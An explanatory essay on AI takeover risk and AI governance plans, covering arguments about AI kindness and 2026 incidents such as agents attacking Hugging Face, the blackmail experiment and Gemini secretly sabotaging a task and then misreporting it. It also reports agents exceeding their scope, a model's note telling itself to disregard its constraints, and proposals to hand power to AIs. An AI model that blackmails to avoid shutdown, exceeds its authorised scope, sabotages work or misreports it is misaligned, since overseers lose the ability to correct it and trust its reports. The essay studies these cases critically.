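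People might not be able to get the sunlight by working for the AI, because it could get more from using the sunlight itself than from accepting whatever they could make with it. Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but the law compares trade with no trade, not with conquest. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes most of the buns and Sylvania most of the hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. However, Freedonia might gain more by taking Sylvania's land and putting its own workers there.

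Yudkowsky also doubts that we can rely on AIs wanting little. He argues that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. For us to be safe, every superintelligence would have to be easygoing, and even then one might build a more ambitious assistant to save itself trouble. Yudkowsky favours an international treaty to stop anyone from developing superintelligence.

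In the sunlight essay, Yudkowsky argues only that the size of the solar system wouldn't protect us from an AI that didn't care about us. He accepts that an AI that did care could easily keep us alive. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The remaining question is whether an AI would care even a little.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks a superintelligent AI might care about everyday human affairs. His exchange with Soares appears in the LessWrong post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thinks people would spend well over a millionth. To him, Soares and Yudkowsky seem very confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth, which for humanity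 today would be roughly $100 a year.

Humans are our only example of minds this intelligent, and evolution made them somewhat kind without anyone intending it. Christiano sees no good reason to expect AIs to be a million times less kind than humans. The more varied and untidy an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. Training might not remove a weak preference for kindness, because it would rarely affect how well the AI performed. But he thinks that training an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would remove it. He also thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

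Soares replies that an AI could "care" about people in many ways, most of which would not help us. It might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. He asks whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. The AI might also prefer to use the same resources for something else, just as someone who would pay $5 to give all fish what they want might rather spend it on turning the fish into creatures capable of friendship. Christiano answers that someone trying to help a weaker species would normally notice if the species hated the help, and try something else.

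Christiano's argument about survival is stronger than Soares's, because an AI does not need a perfect theory of human welfare to recognize that people object to being killed. Soares's worry about how people would live is harder to answer, because an AI could keep everyone alive and still reshape them to suit its own preferences.

Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Sheltering people while wrecking the rest of the Earth would take even less, so a slightly kind AI might save people but not the places they live. It could do so because of its own preferences or through trade with others who wanted people to survive, such as aliens it met later.

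Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AIs which took over would have at least a small motive of this kind, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. An AI might be too impatient to accept the delay, too pressed by competition with other AIs, or too busy to act on such a minor priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and prevents people from dying in the industrial expansion. People could still die in the takeover itself. He estimates that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die, with a 25% chance of extinction.

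Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, and his figures depend heavily on the 85%. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, objects that people would fight back instead of passively dying as factories spread, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. All of these estimates assume AI has already taken power, and Greenblatt notes that people would lose power even if everyone lived.

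### An AI that learned about the world from people

Bostrom wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. Developers have since built language models by training them on enormous amounts of human writing and then rewarding them for being useful to people. Most of what these models know about is human affairs, including everyday matters such as cooking, divorce and parking disputes, so the sand-counting AI seems a poor guide to their interests.

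This history gives Christiano another reason to expect some kindness from AI. AI systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and they work in settings where kindness to people is rewarded. He thinks this predicts kindness in AIs at least as well as anything would have predicted it in humans. Bostrom thought that an AI copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though he warned that the copying or later changes could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser copy, so the warning applies more strongly to it.

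An AI could also be interested in people without wishing them well. Greenblatt suggests that because people are so prominent in training, an AI might develop preferences specifically about them, including some that would be terrible for them. For example, an AI that learned to seek approval might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, which he counts as equivalent to killing them. He thinks active motives to kill people, or do something as bad, are unlikely, and gives them about a 4% chance of causing extinction.

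It is easier to imagine a milder case, in which a system trained entirely to solve people's problems keeps solving them when nobody has asked. It could rewrite a school's timetable, settle a quarrel over allotments and steer couples towards better marriages, all out of real concern for the people involved. People who wanted to make their own mistakes might find such a system harder to live with than one that ignored them.

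### Control of a few levers

An AI that spared people but didn't want to manage them might control only energy, weapons and the making of other AIs. Some people propose giving an AI limited powers like these, as a "night watchman", but an AI could also take such powers without asking.

The town council would still set the school terms and decide who could water their lawns. Residents could still marry, worship, sue each other and vote. Many might notice little difference at first, since defence was never the council's responsibility. National governments would lose much more, including control over defence and most of their energy policy.

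Even a few powers can affect much of local life. Pumps need electricity, so whoever controls the supply also limits what the council can do about a drought. To stop people from building a rival, the AI would have to know what they were doing with their computers, and might need to inspect universities or read engineers' messages. Bostrom suggests that an AI with no serious rivals might still withhold useful technologies if it was unsure of its hold on power, because they would also make rebellion easier. A ban on dangerous research could therefore deprive the town of medicines or machines that it would never hear about.

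Britain had a similar arrangement with the princely states of India, whose rulers largely ran their internal affairs while Britain controlled defence and foreign relations. Britain could also step in when it chose, and in 1875 it deposed the ruler of Baroda. The town's self-government would be just as conditional. Its residents could vote out the council but not the AI, and no local vote could stop the AI from taking the reservoir to cool its computers.

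## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions

AI companies already run agents, models that use computer tools to work on a task for hours or days with little supervision. In 2026 some of these agents broke into the systems of real organisations, though there is no public record of one trying to govern anyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified weakness. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to message each other, and about 700 of those joined a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

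OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. They were unpaid, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how ExploitGym scored them, more than to steal answers. Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way, and agents given those tasks looked for another way to pass. The agents believed that a scorer would read the records of their work to check that they had followed the rules. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about it.

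Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack took part. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

Some of what happened on the message board looks like a small government. Agents assigned each other work, put holds on shared equipment and gave others a chance to veto risky plans. One agent organised hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. It hoped that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs in its test, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no sign of this. An agent that wanted control of Hugging Face for its own sake would have had a reason to continue it.

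Other agents, sometimes after pressure from their peers, ran experiments for the group even though this would probably make them fail their own tasks. A few crashed or ended their own runs. This doesn't fit the idea that AIs will do anything to keep existing, although many of these agents had already reasoned that they had almost no chance of passing.

The investigation had serious limits. It did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

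Stuart Russell calls the episode a "significant loss of control". According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he said that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems. OpenAI described the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit". A United Nations scientific panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI. Russell and OpenAI could both be right, because people can lose control in this sense to a system that has no interest in controlling them.

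### Other incidents of 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, had a smaller incident in July. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual misuse filters, took the other two.

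Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything. AISI found no evidence that they had harmed anyone. It was most concerned about a sequence in which Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer, using sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour that nobody had specifically asked for. The maintainer rejected Mythos 5's code.

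In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and went beyond its authorised task without checking back, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It was also less likely to stop before finishing a job, according to *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. If training rewards agents for getting past obstacles, some may come to treat a missing permission as another obstacle, which would explain a lot of overreach without any desire for power.

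AISI's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra fit this explanation. In simulations, Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on other people's software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports AISI's cautions that OpenAI's standard safeguards were off and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

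In October, the company Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the real problem set, and sent its staff 487 messages in three hours. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, says that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon but that Epoch AI could not confirm this.

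OpenAI disclosed four further incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. The company suspects that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but is not sure. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

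These disclosures have made it easy to suspect AI whenever something fails. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) attributes a series of outages in November at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and several other organisations to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. After the outages, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said a contact of his thought superintelligence could be responsible.

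### The blackmail experiment

Real incidents are hard to interpret because nobody can rerun them with one detail changed. Anthropic's experiment *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, could be rerun this way. Researchers gave each of 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI that managed email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Alex's assigned goal was to advance American industrial competitiveness. Alex learned from the company's emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that Johnson was having an affair.

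In the main version, the company was also changing its strategy in a way that conflicted with Alex's goal. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models rarely did it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini misunderstood the original scenario, and in an adapted version they blackmailed him in 9% and 1% of runs.

Some models still acted harmfully when the researchers gave them only the threat of replacement or only the conflict over goals. When they faced neither, every model carried on with its ordinary work. Telling the models not to endanger people or misuse personal information made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

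Critics objected that the scenario forced the choice. The threat, the deadline and the secret all arrived in one small batch of emails, and the AI had almost no other way to save itself. Anthropic conceded that it had deliberately closed off gentler options. The objection is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast of how often AI used in offices will blackmail people. It is less helpful in explaining why a model with no good options didn't accept being replaced.

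When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. Suspecting a test seems to have made the model behave better, which is some evidence against the possibility that the models were just playing along with an obvious test. However, what a model writes about its beliefs may not be what drives its behaviour.

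Some later models did much better. Outside testers reran the scenario on 22 models and found that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did either, but it identified the scenario as a test. The experiment was famous by then, so a good result could mean that a model had better values, or only that its training data included this scenario.

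Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), therefore used new scenarios. In one, an AI works as a research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this could leave the model unable to say it withdraws its consent, but the project leader has overruled it. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the procedure ineffective and reported a normal result, then confessed when the leader asked directly what had happened.

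Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it did in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Models intervened openly much more often. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or altered the work in 13 of 20 runs but told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and refined this one partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which belongs to a competitor of Anthropic. They warn against using the results to rank models.

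### What developers tell their models about power

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents describing how their models should behave. In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object, or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should do so openly. It must never help any person or group seize illegitimate, total control over society. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without anyone noticing, including the model itself.

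The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from adopting goals beyond those their instructions imply. Forbidden goals include self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and accumulating computing power or credentials. So both companies have written rules against several of the means on Bostrom's list. Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, according to Lynch and colleagues.

In tests, models follow these rules only some of the time. The constitution also tells Claude not to secretly sabotage its work or deceive the people it works for, and to behave the same whether or not anyone is watching. In the research scenario, five Claude models hid nothing in 100 runs, but in 39 of them they broke the rule about accepting other people's decisions by stopping or changing the work without permission.

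Companies' tests of their own models can also give a different impression from outside tests. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that GPT-6 Astra went out of scope more often in simulated attacks. Both results could be correct, because the tests differed and AISI ran its own without the usual safeguards. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that getting similar scores on tests the model can spot more easily means OpenAI is losing ground.

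OpenAI accepts that a model can pass fixed safety tests and behave differently in real work. The difference can be for the better. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the models most inclined to reason about how they were being evaluated heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

### Overreach and a wish to govern

The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that agents will exceed their authority to finish a task, but not that they have a lasting aim to govern people. Suppose the waterworks AI broke into the council's computers to find out how inspectors graded its water, and left once it knew. The town would have good reason to switch it off, but not much reason to think it wanted to run the town. That conclusion would be more plausible if the AI stayed after it had its answer, began setting taxes, and did the same in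 other towns where its task was different. The 2026 incidents are mostly like the first case.

The incident that comes closest to showing an attitude toward human authority occurred during the training of an unreleased version of Astra. On 27 occasions the model left notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) quotes part of one note: "You do not answer to corporations or governments". The note also tells the model to treat the user as an equal and feel no obligation to be subservient. The wording resembles prompts that people write to make chatbots drop their rules, so the model may have been repeating something it had read. Even taken at face value, the note rejects being governed without claiming a right to govern anyone else, though a model that acted on it would be hard to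 correct.

In other experiments, models acted on their own moral judgement rather than trying too hard to finish a task. Gemini sabotaged its task because it objected to it. In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, GPT-5.5 discovered that its user was misleading investors and warned them, even though he had told it to stop taking actions. In both cases the model replaced someone else's decision with its own, though many people would approve of the warning. An AI that had enough power and did this often enough would in practice be governing people, even if it had never planned to.

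An AI could also do enormous damage with no such plan. Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. His warning applies even if the swarm is only optimizing for a good score. His company competes with OpenAI, but it has had incidents of its own.

Mowshowitz treats this kind of overreach as an early form of instrumental convergence. As that theory predicts, the agents sought access and information because these were useful for their tasks. A more ordinary explanation is that developers rewarded persistence and then gave agents tasks they could not complete. The two explanations are compatible, but we can't tell from either whether a much more capable system would keep going until it controlled people.

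No AI agent has clearly tried to govern, but that isn't strong evidence against the prediction either. Today's agents have had no realistic chance of ruling anyone, and an AI that wanted lasting control would have good reason to wait. The fall in blackmail rates suggests that developers can train models out of some bad behaviour once they know what to look for. But they can't safely give a superintelligence a real chance to take permanent control to see what it does.

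## Two plans for an AI that governs by moral reflection

Some people would still give a superintelligence control if they were confident it would govern well. They would then have to decide what it should aim for. A list of values written today would contain today's mistakes, and an AI that followed it could impose them forever. Two plans try to avoid this by leaving the AI to work out what is worth doing. In the first, the AI predicts what people would want after long reflection. In the second, it does the moral thinking itself.

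In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes oracles, genies and sovereigns. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next. A sovereign, which both plans call for, has a broad mandate and acts on it without waiting for orders. At the waterworks, an oracle would tell the council how long the reservoir will last, a genie would mend the dam when told to, and a sovereign would look after the town's water indefinitely and decide for itself what needed doing. If the council always followed the oracle's advice, the oracle would have much of a sovereign's power, but the council could still ignore the advice.

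### Acting on what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence work out what every human would choose if they knew more or had thought for longer, and act where the results agree. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating people's volition, and he distinguishes volition from decision. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, and his volition is to have box B.

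The AI would imagine people as they would be if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, the AI would not treat killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. It would also be cautious about wishes that nobody today could understand. If our distant future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we couldn't comprehend, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

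Suppose the town tries a small version of this plan. Half the residents are growers, 30% live on the hill, and 20% care most about the river and its wildlife. The growers want a bigger dam to get more water, but the AI predicts that they would drop the idea if they knew how much leaks from the old pipes. On other matters, the three groups would still disagree however much they reflected. The table gives invented scores, out of ten, for the strength of each group's wishes after reflection, with a minus sign for opposition. Yudkowsky offers no formula, so this AI multiplies each score by the group's share of the town.

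| Proposal | Growers (50%) | Hill (30%) | River group (20%) | Total for | Total against | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mend the pipes | 8 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 0 | Mends them |
| Drain the marsh for farmland | 2 | 0 | −9 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Leaves the marsh alone |
| Give growers all the saved water | 7 | −6 | −5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | Leaves the decision to the town |

The growers would win an ordinary vote on the marsh by 50 to 20, but the AI spares it because they hardly care about draining it, while the river group cares a great deal about keeping it. The growers come out ahead on the saved water, but only narrowly, and Yudkowsky wants strong agreement with no strong disagreement against it. He also wants the AI to require more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to rule one out. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely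 rather than guess.

Yudkowsky announced in the same paper that it was already obsolete. He had changed the idea's purpose, though people sometimes think he gave it up at once. He had been describing a pleasant world to live in, and now wanted only a first step, in which the AI asks what humanity would like to replace it with. The answer might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He also came to think that the rules about compromise might not belong in this step, since people who later wanted to abolish them would have to compromise over how to do it.

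### Whose wishes count, and whether they agree

The plan gives equal weight to everyone now alive. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that sets out Yudkowsky's later view, defends this partly on grounds of fairness and partly on grounds of politics. People who disagree about almost everything else might agree on "everyone alive" because it is the obvious choice. One commenter there thinks it is much less obvious, since a rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might include the dead, and a parent of many children might include future generations. Equal weights would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Equal weighting is not neutral, as the commenter argues, but neither is any other weighting, and equal weighting is easier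 to defend to a stranger.

Animals get no weight of their own. Arbital's answer is that if people would care about animals after reflection, the AI will protect them anyway, and if people would not, including animals from the start could make a mistake permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. A minority of people who cared about animals could be enough to protect them, as the river group was enough to save the marsh, but the marsh survived only because the growers had little to gain from draining it.

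Digital minds that nobody has created yet are in a worse position. In 2004 Yudkowsky considered a case in which only 20% of people would be kind, even after reflection. The other 80% might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility but refused to write in a rule against it, because he thought programmers who adjusted the plan until they liked the result would be taking over the world. He did accept that the programmers could refuse to run the plan.

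Arbital suggests a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would first work out what the project's contributors would want, then use that to approve or reject the plan based on what everyone would want. If it rejected the plan, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would care nothing for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would still reject the result, the AI would shut down. This would give digital minds some protection, but only if the contributors were kinder than everyone else. It also gives the builders a special role, though Yudkowsky insisted in 2004 that they deserved no bigger vote than anyone else.

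People's wishes might also differ, in which case, according to Arbital, the AI should leave the matter alone. For example, if people all want not to die but want different pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them order their own pizza. This approach works less well for the town's saved water, because leaving that decision to the town means leaving it to whoever controls the council. If the growers control it, they get the water because the AI did not intervene.

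Bargaining between groups with opposed wishes can go badly wrong. One proposal starts from a lottery in which everybody has an equal chance of becoming dictator, and then looks for a deal that people prefer to the lottery. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, while 1% want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person the lottery is worth

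0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would be better off handing over all the world's resources in return for a promise not to create hell. Thomas Cederborg pointed out the problem, and in a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted that it rules out the lottery as a starting point. He added that anyone who could miss this problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out the plan.

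He still treats coherent extrapolated volition as the ideal aim for a superintelligence, but only for people who are extremely confident that they can align it. He thinks the first advanced AI should do some limited task that removes the immediate danger. A project's members might agree in advance to try coherent extrapolated volition with their second AI.

Even then, somebody would have to decide whether it had worked. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no. In Arbital's version, the judge sits in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that nobody can tell the programmers what to adjust. The judge would have to tell a moral improvement from a fault in the program when both looked appalling. Yudkowsky expects any good future to contain things that horrify us, as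 the America of 2000 would have horrified many people in 1800. An ancient Greek judge might have rejected a peaceful future because it had too few glorious deaths in battle.

### An AI with moral judgement of its own

The second plan comes from Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. These AIs would study moral arguments and sometimes change their aims as a result.

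He argues first that AIs could be more virtuous than people, because developers can try to make them as compassionate and scrupulous as they like, while evolution did not design people to be good. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people, and that if Claude were coherent enough to be president, he would usually prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. He also expects AIs to become far more competent than people at problems such as sharing out the resources of space without wasting them on competition, or stopping small groups from using future technology to destroy whole civilisations. AIs would also be quick, which matters because some threats during an intelligence explosion might develop faster than any human could respond.

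If superintelligence arrives, the claim about competence looks safe because it is nearly true by definition. The claim about virtue rests mostly on how AIs answer difficult questions. Weeks after Adelstein published his essay in June 2026, OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face that they recognised as unethical, so sound moral opinions are not enough to show that an AI will act well.

He doesn't propose handing control to the AIs of 2026, and he sets six conditions for a handover. People should have strong evidence that the AIs are aligned, either from their conduct when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings. The AIs should be good at philosophy and willing to hold moral views that people reject. They should not want to lock in their present values, but their preferences should be coherent enough to change only for good reasons. They should be immensely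 more intelligent than people before taking over most decisions. Finally, they should have been tested on lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then spent time advising people on the most important decisions.

These conditions would rule out a reckless handover, but the tests would give the AI less power than governing would. Courts, competitors and customers would restrain an AI that ran a company well for ten years, and it might behave differently once it controlled the courts.

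### Moral truth and the solar system

Adelstein wants the AI to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is, even when this conflicts with what people now value. He thinks a small moral mistake could waste most of what the future might contain. He illustrates this with two theories about population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theories count a new life as good only if its welfare is above some threshold.

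Totalists and critical-level theorists can each think the other's ideal future would be a disaster or close to one. Suppose resources could support either 1,000 billion people with a welfare of 1 each or 1 billion people with a welfare of 10 each. A totalist scores these futures at 1,000 and 10, so choosing the smaller population loses 99% of the possible value. With the threshold at 5, a critical-level theorist scores the larger population at 1,000 × (1 − 5) = −4,000 and the smaller one at 1 × (10 − 5) = 5.

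Adelstein guesses that a fair compromise among reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best future, and that a future with no moral plan would achieve less than 10% of the compromise's value. If there are no moral truths, he would accept the compromise. The AI would act like a parliament in which each moral theory had seats in proportion to its support among people who had reflected ideally. This is very close to Yudkowsky's plan. The two plans might not differ much even if moral truths exist, because Adelstein thinks our ideally reflective selves would care about those truths. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with him, he prefers telling AIs to do what is objectively good but expects this to converge with what people would want on reflection.

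The plans differ more in what the AI would do. Yudkowsky's AI would make a prediction about people, which could be wrong, while Adelstein's would reach its own moral conclusions. If Adelstein's AI decided that the town should flood itself to make room for something better, the residents could not object that it had misread their wishes.

To make this easier to accept, Adelstein proposes dividing space between humans and reflective AIs. Humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of resources, and the AIs would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so both sides could get nearly everything they want. He admits that people might be horrified if the AIs filled those galaxies with vast numbers of lives barely worth living. The compromise would also allow serious moral mistakes near home, which he is willing to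 accept.

The deal is attractive if the AIs keep it. But they would control nearly all the energy and matter in the universe, so nobody in the solar system could stop them from breaking it. People would be relying on the AIs' virtue, as the Indian princes relied on Britain's restraint.

### Checking an AI's moral judgement

If people can't agree about population ethics, they may not be able to tell whether an AI has got it right. In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein estimates about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that evolution did not select people for philosophical insight, yet people seem to have some.

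He suggests an "escalating ladder" in which each generation of AIs assesses the next. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could start by training AIs slightly better at philosophy than themselves. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

Mistakes could accumulate across generations. Suppose each generation has a 95% chance of recognising better moral reasoning, and one failure spoils every generation after it. The chance that ten generations all succeed would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The real figure might be higher if later generations noticed earlier errors, or lower if each learned to write whatever impressed its graders. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubts that repeated self-evaluation works as well as it would need to. Adelstein concedes that an ideal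 Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case more skill would never make them agree.

Adelstein thinks a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman may be more promising. Developers would train many superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best in fields where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and forecasting, and ask the most successful ones their moral questions. This avoids asking people to judge reasoning they can't follow, but it assumes that ways of reasoning that work in those fields also work in ethics. Ignoring its intuitions might help a system predict droughts but prevent it from seeing what is wrong with cruelty. Adelstein accepts that ethics may need the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning, though he hopes that a superintelligence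 would avoid common human biases.

Adelstein also has to explain how anyone would know whether the AI had found an objective truth or merely a view it favored. He proposes asking the AI, once people are confident that it is good at philosophy. This need not be circular, since a patient can sensibly ask a doctor whether an illness has a cure if the doctor has a record of successful treatments that the patient can check. Shulman's plan might provide a similar record. The ladder would not, because the first people to grade the AI would be philosophers with their own views on whether moral truths exist. An AI trained to reason in ways they found convincing might simply give them better arguments for those views.

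It would be worse for the AI to wrongly claim that it had found moral truth than to wrongly deny that there is any, because it could then overrule every human value and believe it was right to do so. An AI that denied moral truth would still seek a compromise among human values. Making the AI respect that compromise whichever answer it gave would be safer, but Adelstein would then lose the best futures, which are the main reason for his plan.

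### A quadrillion digital minds

Adelstein accepts that a handover would take decisions away from people, but thinks the benefits to future beings could easily outweigh this. He cites Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, but warns readers not to take the number literally. People might neglect these minds as they have neglected animals and foreigners. If AIs would be more likely to protect digital minds, he argues, a handover would benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a say. He thinks one way to bring about a handover would be to give digital minds votes.

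The number does nearly all the work in this argument. If a handover raised each digital mind's chance of a good life by only one in a million, the expected benefit would be

10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁹

That is a billion good lives for each human. But if a handover lowered the chances of beings in the far future by one in a million, the loss would be just as large. Nobody can estimate a handover's effect on those beings to within one part in a million, so the calculation magnifies a guess about whether it would help or harm them.

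The same multiplication would justify killing the person, not just taking away her vote, if killing her helped digital minds as much. Someone who believes in individual rights will take that as a reason not to decide the matter by the total. Adelstein replies that no one has to be a utilitarian to be appalled by the neglect of whole galaxies of conscious beings. That's true, and it is a good reason to outlaw mistreating digital minds. People could do this without giving up control, though Adelstein doubts they would.

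### Lock-in and taking power back

Handing power to an AI could lock in its values. Adelstein replies that leaving people in power could lock in theirs, and that people have often locked in harmful institutions for long periods. He sees no obvious reason why it would be safer to start with people in charge and perhaps hand power to AIs later than to start with AIs in charge and perhaps hand it back.

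One reason is that people who keep power can still hand it over later, whereas an AI that has it may refuse to give it back, and a superintelligence could probably enforce that refusal. Adelstein would like an early handover to include a legal way for people to retake control, such as a constitutional convention. He would also train AIs to worry about lock-in. But a legal procedure works only if the ruler obeys the law. It would protect people from an AI that governed badly by mistake and stepped down when asked, but not from one that wanted to stay in power.

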